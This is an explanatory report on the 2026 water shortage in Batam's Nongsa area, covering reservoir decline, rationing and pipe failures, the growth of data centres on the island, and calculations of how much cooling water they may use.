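ABH and BP Batam blame low rainfall, made worse by El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that usually brings dry weather to Indonesia. The Straits Times describes the 2026 El Niño as strong, but none of these accounts gives the year's rainfall in millimetres. Tribun Batam reported in 2020 that the island used to get more than 2,000 millimetres a year. That agrees with the monthly average of 171 millimetres that Batam Pos gave in 2017 as normal for the Duriangkang area. Rain gauge data from BMKG, Indonesia's weather agency, would show how far 2026 fell below this.

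Between 10 August and 8 September the Nongsa reservoir fell by about 4 centimetres a day, faster than in February, even though ABH was taking out less and less water. This is partly because the reservoir narrows towards the bottom, so removing the same volume lowers the surface further. Still, such a steep fall suggests that very little water was flowing in.

The Duriangkang reservoir, which has a different catchment, was shrinking too. Its surface stood at 6.10 metres above sea level on 21 November, according to *Volume Air Menyusut, Waduk Duriangkang Bisa Bertahan 250 Hari Tanpa Hujan* (Sultan, 2026). Both reservoirs fell in the same season, so a purely local cause in Nongsa is unlikely, although Duriangkang was also meeting extra demand by then. The official explanation, drought, is therefore plausible, even without rainfall figures to show how severe it was.

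### From a low flow to a dry tap

ABH could not share 40 litres per second equally, which would have given every home about half its usual water. As in the stress areas, homes near the plant and on low ground draw water first, because water loses about one bar of pressure for every 10 metres it climbs and loses further pressure to friction along a long pipe.

Ginda said the water was distributed in tiers by elevation, and warned that people on higher ground could still have trouble at certain hours. Since 18 September, ABH had also cut supply hours and lowered the pressure in Nongsa and neighbouring Batu Besar.

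Shorter hours affect the highest houses most, because water reaches them last. In 2017, ATB planned to close the Nongsa plant for about six hours one night to replace a pipe at the intake. Batam Pos reported that ATB expected the supply to take up to 12 hours to recover, because water would fill the low areas first and workers had to let trapped air out of the pipes. If the water runs for only part of the day, the pipes may empty again before it reaches the highest houses. Those houses could have dry taps for weeks while the plant was still running at half its capacity.

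ATB had rationed water differently in the 2015 drought. The Sei Harapan plant's customers, numbering about 15,000, had a fixed weekly rota of one day with water, two without, one with and three without. This was harsh, but households could plan for it, and a full day's flow gave the pipes time to fill. ATB could also send 16 tankers to the affected areas.

The decline of the reservoir explains the worst months well but the earlier ones only in part. Residents of Bakau Serip said on 5 October that they had been without water for three months, or since early July. On 12 August the plant was still producing 65 litres per second, roughly a quarter less than normal. A loss of that size might have been enough to leave the worst-placed houses dry, and the reservoir had probably been falling for some weeks. But it cannot account for Sulastri's trouble, which she told AFP had begun a year earlier.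 The dry spell in February may have contributed, and so may the weak pipes that have left other parts of Batam short of water since long before 2026.

### Why Duriangkang did not make up the loss

Batam had enough spare treatment capacity elsewhere to replace the Nongsa plant, which normally produces 80 to 90 litres per second. The ombudsman's rounded production figure for January was about 230 litres per second below BP Batam's figure for total capacity. The Duriangkang reservoir was also far from empty, but it was difficult to get its water to the north-eastern end of the network.

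The Nongsa and Duriangkang supplies were connected. In 2017 ATB planned a temporary transfer of water from the Duriangkang and Punggur side to speed the recovery after its work on the Nongsa plant. In August 2026 BP Batam said it would make more use of links between the plants, and by early September, according to Widodo, it was supplying homes in Nongsa from Duriangkang. The transfer was probably partial, because on 20 September Ginda still described Duriangkang as a backup in case the Nongsa reservoir failed. *Waduk Nongsa Berhenti Beroperasi, BP Batam Alihkan Pasokan Air dari Duriangkang* (Widodo, 2026) reports that BP Batam switched the supply to Duriangkang after the plant closed.

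Five days later the flow in Nongsa was still weak, and residents of Bakau Serip were still complaining. Batam Pos reported on 26 October that BP Batam now regarded a new connection to Batu Besar as the permanent solution. This suggests that the existing pipes could not carry enough. The data centres, however, have a special pipe that BP Batam laid from Duriangkang, according to a park director's account in Tamil Murasu.

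The protest of 25 November also suggests that the link was the weak point. With the Nongsa plant closed, any piped water that Teluk Mata Ikan had until mid-November came from elsewhere on the island, most likely Duriangkang. This replacement supply failed in the days before the protest, possibly because of a broken pipe, a faulty pump or low pressure.

### Broken pipes and power cuts

Several faults added to the shortage. The first on record was in a distribution pipe at the Batamindo industrial park, which workers repaired on 29 August. This was apparently the repair that left Batu Aji and other western neighbourhoods without water for almost three days. At the start of September, the ombudsman's staff still found interruptions in various parts of the city, according to Ombudsman RI's *Krisis Air Bersih di Batam Memburuk* (2026). The ombudsman's account does not connect the Batamindo fault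 with the Nongsa reservoir.

Another pipe failed in Nongsa around 19 September, when hundreds of residents went to the office of the special economic zone. Nona Pricillia Ohei, a spokeswoman for the provincial police, told Ahmadi S that the damage had affected everyone, including the zone. ABH confirmed a problem in the network but also blamed the low reservoir. ABH's cut to 40 litres per second had taken effect only the day before the protest, so residents were probably affected by both the damage and the cut, and repairing the pipe would not end the cut.

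Ginda told AFP that an electrical fault had further disrupted the supply, but the published account does not include a date for it. He may have meant the blackout that hit Batam on 12 and 13 October, or a smaller failure at a single plant. The blackout is much better documented. Jawa Pos lists 11 affected treatment plants, including Nongsa and all five at Duriangkang. Ariastuty Sirait of BP Batam said backup generators were keeping production at only about 30 per cent.

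If she meant 30 per cent of the 4,200 litres per second that the ombudsman reported in January, the island was producing about 1,300 and had lost 2,900, more than thirty times the normal output of the Nongsa plant. While it lasted, the blackout was a far larger failure than the closure of the reservoir, and it hit both Nongsa's own plant and its backup source. Supply would have taken some hours to recover after the power returned, because emptied pipes have to refill from the bottom. But the blackout came a week after the blockade of the park, so it cannot explain the shortage that people were protesting about.

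### Sand and silt

Hendrik accepts that El Niño can reduce the supply, but he also blames how the authorities have allocated land around the reservoir. The catchment contains old sand pits, and an aerial photograph that Akar Bhumi gave to Batam Pos shows a site near the dam where people wash sand. The group suspects that this is making sediment build up faster.

Soil under trees soaks up rain and releases it slowly, which keeps streams running for a while after the rain stops. Bare ground lets water run off quickly and carry sand into the reservoir. As the sand settles, the reservoir holds less water and runs out sooner in a dry spell. In the published reports, neither Hendrik nor BP Batam gives a figure for the storage lost to sediment in Nongsa, so how much it contributed to the shortage is a matter of judgement.

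Hendrik's demand figures are less convincing. Citing the city's 2026 environmental status report, he told Batam Pos that Batam's 1.39 million people need 280 million cubic metres of water a year for domestic use, but only 139 million are available. That demand would be about 550 litres per person per day, more than five times the 100-litre guideline. The figure for available water is almost exactly what the treatment plants could produce in a year at their full capacity of 4,429 litres per second. His "deficit" of 141 million cubic metres therefore seems to compare an inflated demand with the plants' capacity, and is a poor guide to how much rain the island can collect.

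Hendrik projected that domestic demand in Nongsa district would be 20 million cubic metres in 2026, against 1.9 million from the reservoir. If that projection uses the same rate per person, it implies a population of about 100,000. At 100 litres a day each, they would need about 3.6 million cubic metres a year, still more than the 2.5 to 2.8 million that the plant produces at its normal rate. This gap is much smaller than Hendrik's, but it supports his point that the reservoir is too small for the whole district even in a good year.

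### Repairing the reservoir

Hendrik argued in *Pemulihan Waduk Nongsa Tak Cukup Andalkan Hujan Saja* (Sultan, 2026) that rain alone will not restore the reservoir. He described the choice as "water or space", and wants the government to review the land it has allocated in the catchment and, where necessary, offer businesses sites elsewhere so that they do not lose money. He also wants it to restore the catchment and remove the sediment, after a technical study to make sure the digging does not cause new environmental damage.

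BP Batam has begun with smaller steps. On 7 August its deputy Denny Tondano planted bamboo in the catchment, which may help to hold the soil but could not improve the water supply that autumn. After the plant closed in October, BP Batam was preparing to dredge the reservoir and try weather modification. Ginda said in an AFP report in The Straits Times that ABH was trying to increase the capacity of all six reservoirs by dredging, and that cloud seeding was another option in dry periods.

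Dredging could help at Nongsa. At 80 litres per second the plant uses about 6,900 cubic metres a day, so every 100,000 cubic metres of extra usable storage would keep it running for two more weeks. The sediment would have to come from above the level of the intake, since digging below it would mostly add storage the plant can't draw from. Enough rain would also have to fall to fill the new space. Cloud seeding is a weaker remedy for a drought because it needs suitable clouds, which are scarce when the weather is driest.

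The plant restarted on Wednesday 25 November, after enough water had collected. That same day, hundreds of people from Teluk Mata Ikan went to the park. ABH raised the output in steps of 10 litres per second, to a maximum of 40. On 1 December Ginda said that the reservoir had filled but was not yet at its best level. Taking more water could drain it again before rain refilled it.

A full recovery could take much longer. In January 2017, more than a year after the El Niño of 2015, Duriangkang still held only about 60 million of its usual 78 million cubic metres, although rainfall had returned to normal. In November 2026, Sultan reported that the reservoir could last 250 days without rain, up from the five months BP Batam had estimated in February. Either the reservoir had gained water since then or the two estimates assume different rates of use.

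The day after the plant restarted, the mayor, Amsakar Achmad, promised Nongsa a stable water supply from three sources. But in early December the plant was producing no more than it had on 19 September, when hundreds of residents went to the park to ask where their water was.

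## Why are data centres being built in Batam, and how many are there?

Batam attracts data centres mainly because it is close to Singapore, which has little land or power to spare for them. On 29 September 2026, six days before the blockade of Nongsa Digital Park, BP Batam counted 16 projects on the island. Only two were operating, as Widodo reported in *Investasi Data Center Terus Menggeliat* (2026).

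### Singapore's halt

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, usually for other companies. Singapore's data centres had a capacity of about 200 megawatts in 2015 and over 1,000 by 2020, according to *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*, Lim's account of the industry in Singapore, Batam and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. By 2021 they used about 7 per cent of Singapore's electricity. The government had stopped approving new ones in 2019 because land and energy were short.

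Singapore lifted the halt in 2022 but has since released only limited capacity, on strict conditions. The first call for applications offered 80 megawatts, less than a fifth of what a single project in Batam has since contracted for. In 2024 Singapore announced up to 300 megawatts more for "green" data centres. In October 2025 it announced a 700-megawatt data centre park on Jurong Island. The research firm DC Byte expects no data centre there before 2029 or 2030, partly because the park's renewable energy supply does not exist yet. A second call for applications, in December 2025, set tighter rules on green energy and efficiency.

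Singapore's government also encouraged companies to consider Batam, and supported Nongsa Digital Park as a "digital bridge" between the two countries. The Indonesian conglomerate Citramas began developing the park in 2018, next to a film and animation studio. The park became a special economic zone in 2021, and leading data-centre companies bought land there in 2022, according to CNA's *Batam seeks to boost digital economy with data centres and IT training*.

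### Johor first

Most of the business that Singapore turned away went to Johor. Johor's capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to over 900 by the end of 2025, according to DC Byte figures that Lim cites. One company that had bought land in both Johor and Batam told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals came faster. In August 2025, the property consultancy JLL put the capacity in full use in Batam at only about 6 megawatts (*Batam*, 2025).

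Johor has since become more selective. In February 2026, 50 people protested at a data-centre site in Gelang Patah, complaining about dust and the industry's demand for water. Weeks later Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country had stopped all new applications for data centres unrelated to AI. The authorities also judge requests for water more strictly, and operators who use less than 85 per cent of the power they declared must pay a penalty.

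These limits may push some projects towards Batam, but they did not start the boom, because companies had bought land in Nongsa four years earlier. The big developers are also staying in Johor. In October 2026 seven banks added 3.67 billion dollars to the Johor financing of DayOne, the largest developer in Batam, according to *Batam Data Center Market* from the industry directory Baxtel. Lim says companies want sites in all three places in case one of them has a power failure or political trouble.

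### Cables, costs and taxes

Data takes longer to travel farther, so a data centre serving Singapore should be within about 50 to 100 kilometres, or 40 for uses such as remote surgery. Batam is close enough, and Florent Blot of BW Digital, a Singapore company building in the park, told CNA that the delay is under two milliseconds. Mike Wiluan, the park's chief executive, counts 13 existing fibre-optic cables and two more on the way, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). In July 2026, Indonesia's economic affairs minister, Airlangga Hartarto, attended the landing of a new cable between Nongsa and Changi in Singapore, according to Antara News's *Batam data center industry posts 22 percent annual growth* (2026). Companies also like the island's low risk of earthquakes and floods.

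Land and power are supposed to be cheaper too. iDNES.cz lists lower operating costs among Batam's attractions but gives no prices. Lim gives electricity prices only for Johor, where a kilowatt-hour costs 13 to 17 Singapore cents, compared with 30 in Singapore. Power in Batam has been hard to get. JLL expected shortages to limit growth until 2026 or 2027, and said companies were buying land in the hope of getting power later. But Pratama found that the island's grid had a reserve margin of 37 per cent. JLL and Pratama could both be right if the power stations had spare capacity but the lines and substations near the sites did not.

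Nicholas Toh of Gaw Capital, the firm behind the park's Golden Digital Gateway data centre, told Pratama that the special economic zone's tax incentives gave Batam an advantage over other new locations. But two large projects are outside the zone, in Kabil's industrial district. Indrama Purba of NeutraDC-Nxera, who heads one of them, said Kabil's infrastructure was more ready than Nongsa's. Good roads and power lines may have mattered more to these companies than the zone's tax breaks.

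### The main projects

Singapore-based DayOne is by far the largest developer. It already operates in Nongsa Digital Park and is building a much bigger site at Kabil. On 17 April 2026 it signed a contract with the state electricity company, PLN, for 450 megawatts, to be phased in during 2026 and 2027, according to Tasyarani (2026), in *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city's second hyperscale data center*. "Hyperscale" centres are very large ones of the kind that the biggest cloud companies use. In *PLN Teken PJBTL Terbesar untuk Data Center di Indonesia*, PLN calls the contract the country's largest for a data centre and gives its size as 511 megavolt-amperes. That unit measures the load on cables and transformers, and the figure is usually somewhat higher than the same contract's power in megawatts. According to a BBC comparison repeated by TVN24, 450 megawatts would supply 350,000 households,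 about as many as Batam has water customers.

In June the Australian company Firmus announced a 360-megawatt AI campus in Batam with DayOne and the chipmaker Nvidia. DayOne is building it, and Firmus will install up to 170,000 Nvidia chips during 2027 and 2028 and sell computing time to AI companies. The Straits Times' *AI start-up Firmus to build data centre in Batam with Nvidia* gives the first quarter of 2027 as the opening date. ServerNews' *Firmus при поддержке NVIDIA развернёт в Индонезии ИИ-кластер из 170 тыс. ускорителей* places the campus on the same Kabil site as the 450 megawatts, so the two figures overlap. The remaining 90 megawatts may be for cooling or for other customers.

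NeutraDC-Nxera is a joint venture of Telkom Indonesia (60 per cent), Singapore's Singtel (35 per cent) and the Indonesian power company Medco (5 per cent). Its three buildings at Kabil will cost 600 million dollars. Indrama expected the first to open in early 2026. By June customers had already taken all its space, according to JPNN's *Data Center Terisi Penuh Sebelum Beroperasi, Telkom Kebut Ekspansi NeutraDC Batam*. But in late August a company official still only hoped it would start operating that year, according to JPNN's *NeutraDC Bidik Ekspansi Data Center di Indonesia Timur, Manado Jadi Second Gateway* (2026).

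The largest newcomer is Equator Gate System, which plans an AI data centre on 30 hectares in Nongsa for about 5 billion dollars, according to Okezone (2026). It signed its power contract on 25 May. JPNN's *Bangun Data Center, PLN Batam & Equator Gate System Perkuat Ekosistem Digital* says PLN will supply the power in stages but does not give the amount.

| Project | Owner | Site | Capacity, megawatts | Status in late 2026 | Source |
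|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nongsa | DayOne | Nongsa Digital Park | 72 | operating, three buildings | Baxtel |
| DayOne Kabil, with the Firmus campus | DayOne | Kabil | 450, including 360 for Firmus | under construction, first part due early 2027 | Tasyarani, The Straits Times, ServerNews |
| NeutraDC-Nxera | Telkom, Singtel, Medco | Kabil | 56 | first building almost finished in August | Pratama, JPNN |
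| Golden Digital Gateway | Gaw Capital, Sinar Primera | Nongsa Digital Park | 5.2, with 20 more planned | first phase operating | JLL |
| BW Digital | BW Digital | Nongsa Digital Park | up to 120 | under construction, first 24 due early 2027 | Antara News, Baxtel |
| Princeton Digital Group | Princeton Digital Group | Nongsa Digital Park | not stated | in doubt | Baxtel |
| Equator Gate System | Equator Gate System | Nongsa | not stated | power contract signed in May | Okezone |

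These capacities are what the companies have built, ordered or planned, not measurements of power use. Some probably cover only the computers (the IT load), while a power contract also has to cover cooling. The 72 megawatts for DayOne's Nongsa buildings is the least certain of the operating figures, because JLL reported only 5 megawatts in operation in August 2025 and Baxtel lists the third building as both operating and under construction.

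### Ten, sixteen or eighteen

BP Batam's count of 16 in September is the clearest, because it gives the stage of each group of projects. Two projects, DayOne and Golden Digital Gateway, were operating, five were under construction, three were preparing to build, and six were still being negotiated. The first three groups total ten, which matches the number of approved data centres in the BBC's report, and the six in negotiation match the "at least six" applications the BBC said were under review.

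The older figure of "around 18" came from Irfan Syakir, a BP Batam director, who gave it to Pratama in about 2025. It included nine planned centres in Nongsa Digital Park and four expected later, which are probably the 13 facilities that EDB describes as "being developed" in the park. Since then, some plans may have fallen through, or BP Batam may have changed how it counts. Pratama's opening statement that at least 18 data centres "are being built" goes too far, because the 18 included centres that were only planned.

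Other reports have made the same mistake about the 16 projects. A photo caption in *Firmus Gandeng Nvidia, Bangun AI Factory di Batam* (Ahmadi, 2026) says that Batam already has 16 data centres. The Straits Times says the island has at least 16 hyperscale projects due by 2027 or 2028, but BP Batam was still negotiating over six of them, and Golden Digital Gateway, at 5.2 megawatts, is far too small to be hyperscale. Talks can be at a very early stage, as in June, when BP Batam was discussing a billion-dollar data centre with Farmsent Indonesia, which was still exploring the idea (Ahmadi, *Investor Baru Siapkan Rp16,3 Triliun*, 2026).

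The total also depends on whether a "data centre" means a company's site or a single building. CNA reported in February that three sites in the park were complete and starting to operate, but BP Batam counted two operating projects in September, most likely because one list counted DayOne's buildings separately. Baxtel lists 23 facilities across Batam, 11 of them operating. Three of the 11 are DayOne's buildings, and seven are very small sites that BP Batam leaves out, such as one on two floors of an office tower. Baxtel also lists the government's national data centre, which it marks as "in doubt". Earthworks for that project muddied the sea at Teluk Mata Ikan in 2024.

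At the start of October, operators aimed to open four more data centres before the end of the year, according to *Empat Data Center Kejar Operasi* (Widodo, 2026). That looks optimistic, though NeutraDC-Nxera's first building and Golden Digital Gateway's expansion could open in time. BW Digital, which in February also expected to open in 2026, now expects to open in 2027.

### Money promised and money spent

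Official data put investment in Batam's data centres at over 6.7 billion dollars by mid-2026, according to the BBC. *Data Center Mesin Ekonomi Baru* (Ahmadi, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 120 trillion rupiah. Most of this money has probably been promised rather than spent. Investment in Batam across all industries was 69.3 trillion rupiah in 2025, according to *Data Centre Jantung Baru Pertumbuhan Ekonomi* (Ahmadi, 2026), and 29.9 trillion in the first half of 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam's investment surge puts Southeast Asia's industrial gateway on stronger growth path* (2026). Together these come to about 99 trillion, which is less than the figure for data centres alone. In Nongsa Digital Park, data-centre investment had reached 11.4 trillion rupiah (about 680 million dollars) by 2025, BP Batam told CNA.

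BP Batam puts the "potential" value of all 16 projects, including the six it had not yet approved, even higher, at about 500 trillion rupiah (some 30 billion dollars).

### Over 1,100 megawatts by 2030

According to official estimates in the BBC's report, data centres in Batam will need more than 1,100 megawatts by 2030. The two operating sites have a combined capacity of about 77 megawatts, if Baxtel's figure for DayOne is right.

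The published plans add up to roughly the official forecast. Without Equator Gate System, the capacities in the table total about 720 megawatts. In Ahmadi (2026), *Data Center Padat Modal, Serapan Tenaga Kerja Tidak Besar*, the economist Suyono estimates that 100 megawatts of data centre costs 1 to 1.5 billion dollars. At that price, Equator Gate System's 5 billion dollars would buy between 330 and 500 megawatts, bringing the total to between 1,050 and 1,220. Batam would therefore reach the forecast only if nearly all the named projects were finished by 2030 or new ones replaced those that failed.

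Projects elsewhere suggest that some of the capacity planned for Batam may not be built or used. In Johor, data centres had asked for over 1,200 megawatts but were using only slightly more than 600 in June 2025, according to Lim. Baxtel reported in October 2026 that Firmus and a partner had dropped a plan for up to 1,600 megawatts in Australia after building about 42. Still, the Kabil site has a power contract, builders at work and a tenant. In September, Meta, the owner of Facebook, also agreed to rent computing capacity at Firmus's sites in Southeast Asia.

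### How much of it is for AI?

Nobody publishes a breakdown of capacity between AI and other uses, but the 360 megawatts for Firmus are certainly for AI. That is half of the roughly 720 megawatts of stated capacity in the table. If Equator Gate System's AI centre is as large as its budget suggests, AI's share of the total would be around two thirds. NeutraDC-Nxera would add a little more, since one of its first customers is Gorilla Technology, an AI company.

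Toh told Pratama that Golden Digital Gateway, which was already running during the protests, mainly uses air cooling and might need liquid cooling later for AI work. DayOne has not said what its customers do in the Nongsa buildings, which were also running. Most of Batam's AI capacity was therefore still planned or under construction at the time of the protests.

### Jobs, revenue and the grid

Suyono estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre employs 1,500 to 2,000 construction workers for about two years, and then 50 to 150 people to run it. At that rate, even 1,100 megawatts would provide only 1,100 to 3,300 permanent jobs. Most of the 16,500 jobs that BP Batam is targeting in Nongsa Digital Park by 2040 would therefore have to come from the park's other businesses, such as film studios, training schools and start-ups.

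Bambang Hendrawan, the director of Batam State Polytechnic, argues that direct employment is too narrow a measure. The jobs are skilled, in fields such as cooling, networks and cybersecurity, and local contractors and suppliers benefit too. But he wants schools and companies to start training people before the buildings are finished. Suyono is more doubtful that ordinary residents will notice much benefit, because a data centre employs fewer people than a factory, so less wage money reaches local shops.

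Suyono thinks BP Batam could earn 2 to 3 trillion rupiah a year from land leases and utilities. That would exceed its annual budget, and one year's income would cover the repairs in the stress areas that it has been unable to fund. His published remarks do not explain how he arrived at this forecast. The tax advantages that attract companies to the zone also reduce what the government can collect from them.

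Suyono estimates that a 50-megawatt centre might pay PLN 80 to 120 billion rupiah a year for electricity, which looks too low. At full capacity, the centre would use 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would be paying less than 2 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At Johor's lowest price, the bill would be about 720 billion rupiah. Income on that scale could help PLN pay for new power stations and lines. Airlangga has promised more generating capacity, including solar power in Batam, and BP Batam plans floating solar panels on the Duriangkang and Tembesi reservoirs. Neither announcement includes a cost, so it is unclear how much the data centres will add to investment in the grid.

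### An early welcome

Juniardi, the tradesman who thanked God for the industry, told AFP that many residents were glad of it at first. Factories had been Batam's main source of work for decades, so people had reason to expect jobs from new investors. Some found jobs in the park. Jesica Aulia Pardede, a 24-year-old computer science graduate, moved from Medan in 2023 and became a web-development mentor at the park's digital academy. She told CNA that Batam offered "a lot of opportunities".

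CNA also interviewed Gari Dafit Semet, who runs a mangrove tourism business in Bakau Serip, for its February 2026 report. He said water shortages had not yet directly affected his community because people there still used wells, whose water was clear. He worried that Batam might lose the mangroves and forest that help protect its water.

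## How much water would Batam's data centres use?

If Batam's data centres grow to the 1,100 megawatts that officials expect by 2030, they could use between about 1 million and nearly 60 million litres of water a day. Most of that range depends on whether the buildings are cooled by evaporating water. BP Batam has projected 29 million litres a day for nine centres in Nongsa Digital Park by 2032. A site at Kabil would add 3 million, for a total of 32 million.

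All of these figures are forecasts or calculations. Meter readings would be better, but Agus Hasan, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology cited by Berita Harian, says some companies treat their water use as confidential.

### How the heat gets out

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building around the clock. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops that do this. In the first, air or liquid picks up heat from the servers. The second carries the heat to a chiller, which is in effect a large refrigerator. The third carries it from the chiller to the outdoors, and a data centre can lose a lot of water in this loop.

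Many data centres end the third loop in an evaporative cooling tower, where warm water falls through a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the chiller. Evaporation leaves salts behind, so operators regularly replace some of the salty water with fresh water to stop them building up. In Singapore, cooling towers account for up to 97 per cent of a data centre's water use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

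An air-cooled chiller needs no cooling tower and uses very little water. Fans blow outside air over its hot coils, as in a household air conditioner. Hendra Suryakusuma, who chairs Indonesia's association of data-centre companies, said that most of the country's older centres use cooling towers and that newer ones are starting to use air-cooled chillers (Tasyarani, 2026, *Indonesia’s data center boom raises alarm over water use*).

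Direct-to-chip cooling changes the first loop by pumping liquid through metal plates fixed to the processors, which suits AI chips that produce more heat than air can easily remove. The liquid circulates in a closed loop, and hardly any is lost. But *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) points out that the heat still has to leave the building, often through equipment that evaporates water. A company can therefore truthfully describe its cooling as closed-loop while a tower outside uses water all day. *Data Centers* (2026), a study of the industry in Brazil, gives the same warning.

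*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes an American data centre under construction whose closed-loop system recirculates the same water. The project has still secured 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day, mainly for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. That is slightly more than BP Batam's projection for all nine data centres in Nongsa.

Masanet estimates that filling the closed chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes between 468,000 and 1.5 million litres of water. Cooling towers for the same computers would use that much in two to seven hours at the rate typical in Singapore.

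These distinctions make it hard to interpret what companies in Batam have said about their cooling. Gaw Capital told AFP, in a report published by The Straits Times, that its facilities must use "closed-loop" systems, but in the published remarks it did not explain how the heat leaves the building. "Air cooling" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean only that air carries heat away from the servers. NeutraDC-Nxera told Pratama that its Kabil building would have walls of fans on two floors and direct-to-chip cooling on another. Both systems are inside the building, but the 3 million litres of water a day projected for the site suggests that there will be evaporative towers outside.

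### From heat to litres

Engineers compare data centres by their water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses in a year divided by the kilowatt-hours its computers use. A lower number is better. Some operators count all the water piped in, while others subtract what they return for reuse. Counting all of it is more useful for Batam, because water that goes down the drain has still come out of the reservoirs and through the treatment plants.

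*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) gives formulas for estimating the WUE of a site with cooling towers from physics. At 30°C, evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2,430 kilojoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.48 litres of water.

The amount of water flushed out depends on how salty the operator lets the water in the tower become compared with the fresh supply, a ratio known as the cycles of concentration. It equals the amount evaporated divided by one less than the number of cycles. Singtel's *Sustainable scale* describes a tower with seven cycles for Nxera, Singtel's data-centre business and a co-owner of the Kabil site. At seven cycles, the operator flushes out a sixth as much water as evaporates, or 0.25 litres, which brings the total to 1.73 litres. About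 0.02 litres more blows away as droplets.

Finally, the cooling plant adds heat of its own, because its compressors, pumps and fans also run on electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's electricity divided by the computers' electricity. At a PUE of 1.3, every kilowatt-hour for the computers comes with another 0.3 for everything else. If 0.25 of that also leaves through the tower, the calculation is:

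1.48 × 7/6 × 1.25 ≈ 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour

This is consistent with Singapore, where data centres had a median WUE of 2.2 in 2021, according to Mayer Brown. The government wants to lower it to 2.0 or less over ten years.

The calculation leaves out the heat that escapes by warming the air, so a good tower can use less water than this, though a badly run one can use much more. At three cycles of concentration and with 40 per cent extra heat, the same calculation gives 3.1. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites American estimates of 1.99 to 4.00 for traditional evaporative systems and 0.09 to 1.80 for very large modern centres.

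### Heat, humidity and electricity

In a cool climate, a data centre can switch off its chillers for much of the year and use outside air instead. Batam is hot and humid in every month. Tasyarani cites a study that found data centres in lowland cities such as Jakarta and Batam depend on mechanical cooling at high load all year.

A cooling tower can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that evaporation can reach, and in damp air this is only a few degrees below the air temperature. Water from a tower in Batam is therefore usually too warm for ordinary air-cooled servers, so the chillers have to run, which adds heat. But towers evaporate less water per unit of heat in humid air than in a desert. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid cooling with evaporative towers in 57 cities, including Singapore, and found that the WUE ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 and was generally highest in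 hot, dry places.

Water use at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, varies by location. Its *Australia Sustainability Fact Sheet* gives a WUE of 0.10 for Sydney in 2025, while its *Singapore Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 1.57 for Singapore and its *Indonesia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 2.85 for Jakarta. One reason is that Amazon turns on extra water cooling only when it is above about 29°C outside, according to Techzine's *Amazon says its data centers use significantly less water than its competitors*. Sydney is usually cooler than that, but Batam reaches it on most days. Climate can't explain the whole difference, because AWS uses about 80 per cent more water per kilowatt-hour in Jakarta than in Singapore, where the weather is similar. The equipment and the way people run it must matter too.

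Cooling without evaporation usually uses more electricity. An air-cooled chiller releases its heat into warm air, so its compressor needs more power. In Nevada, a data centre that relied mainly on non-evaporative cooling had a PUE 6.4 to 10.2 per cent higher than another of its owner's sites, which relied heavily on evaporation, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*. The gap may be smaller in Batam, because evaporative cooling works less well in humid air.

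If the cooling plant's PUE rises from 1.3 to 1.4, about 8 per cent, each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.1 kilowatt-hour of electricity but uses just over 2 litres less water, or roughly 47 extra kilowatt-hours for every cubic metre of water saved.

New AI hardware could make the choice easier. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can run on cooling water as warm as 45°C, according to Zhang and colleagues. Masanet uses the rule of thumb that a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, can cool water to about 5 degrees above the air temperature. It could therefore supply water at 45°C without a chiller until the air reached 40°C, and Batam does not get that hot. However, warmer chips use more power. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at about 0.28 per cent per degree, so raising the water from 30°C to 45°C would add around 4 per cent to the servers' electricity use.

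Even so, the energy saved on cooling could offset much of that. In *Singapore launches world's first liquid cooling standard for data centres*, a statement on a standard for the tropics, the government agency Enterprise Singapore says that liquid cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by more than 30 per cent compared with traditional air cooling.

Microsoft says in *One Year of Indonesia Central* (2026), about its data centres in Indonesia, that it has begun to introduce designs that use no water for cooling. Its existing sites in Malaysia still rely mainly on evaporation and use water-cooled chillers in warmer periods, according to Microsoft (2025).

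### Testing the published figures

Converting the published projections to litres per kilowatt-hour lets readers compare them with the physics. One megawatt of computers at full power uses 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day. All the water figures below come from Pratama, who took the general estimate from David Mytton, a researcher at Imperial College London.

| Site or estimate | Water | Computers, megawatts | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
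|---|---|---|---|
| Nine centres in Nongsa Digital Park, forecast for 2032 | 29 million litres a day | 285 | 4.2 |
| NeutraDC-Nxera at Kabil, forecast for the finished site | up to 3 million litres a day | 56 | 2.2 |
| Mytton's general estimate | 25.5 million litres a year | 1 | 2.9 |
| Golden Digital Gateway, forecast for 2032 | 881,000 litres a day | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| The same forecast for a larger site | 881,000 litres a day | 20 | 1.8 |
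| The same forecast for the two phases together | 881,000 litres a day | 25.2 | 1.5 |

NeutraDC-Nxera's figure is what one would expect from cooling towers near Singapore, but it is large for the area. When Pratama reported, Kabil Industrial Park supplied about 7.4 million litres a day to 45 companies, and this one site would need two fifths as much. Mytton's estimate is somewhat high but close to what AWS reports for Jakarta.

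The figure of 7.1 litres per kilowatt-hour for Golden Digital Gateway cannot be right for a 5.2-megawatt site, because evaporating that much water would remove nearly five kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour the computers used. Pratama probably combined a water forecast for the expanded site with the capacity of the first phase. The forecast is for 2032, when the site should be larger, and Baxtel lists another phase of 20 megawatts under construction. It is unclear whether the 20 megawatts include the 5.2 already running, but either way, using the larger capacity gives a plausible 1.5 to 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour.

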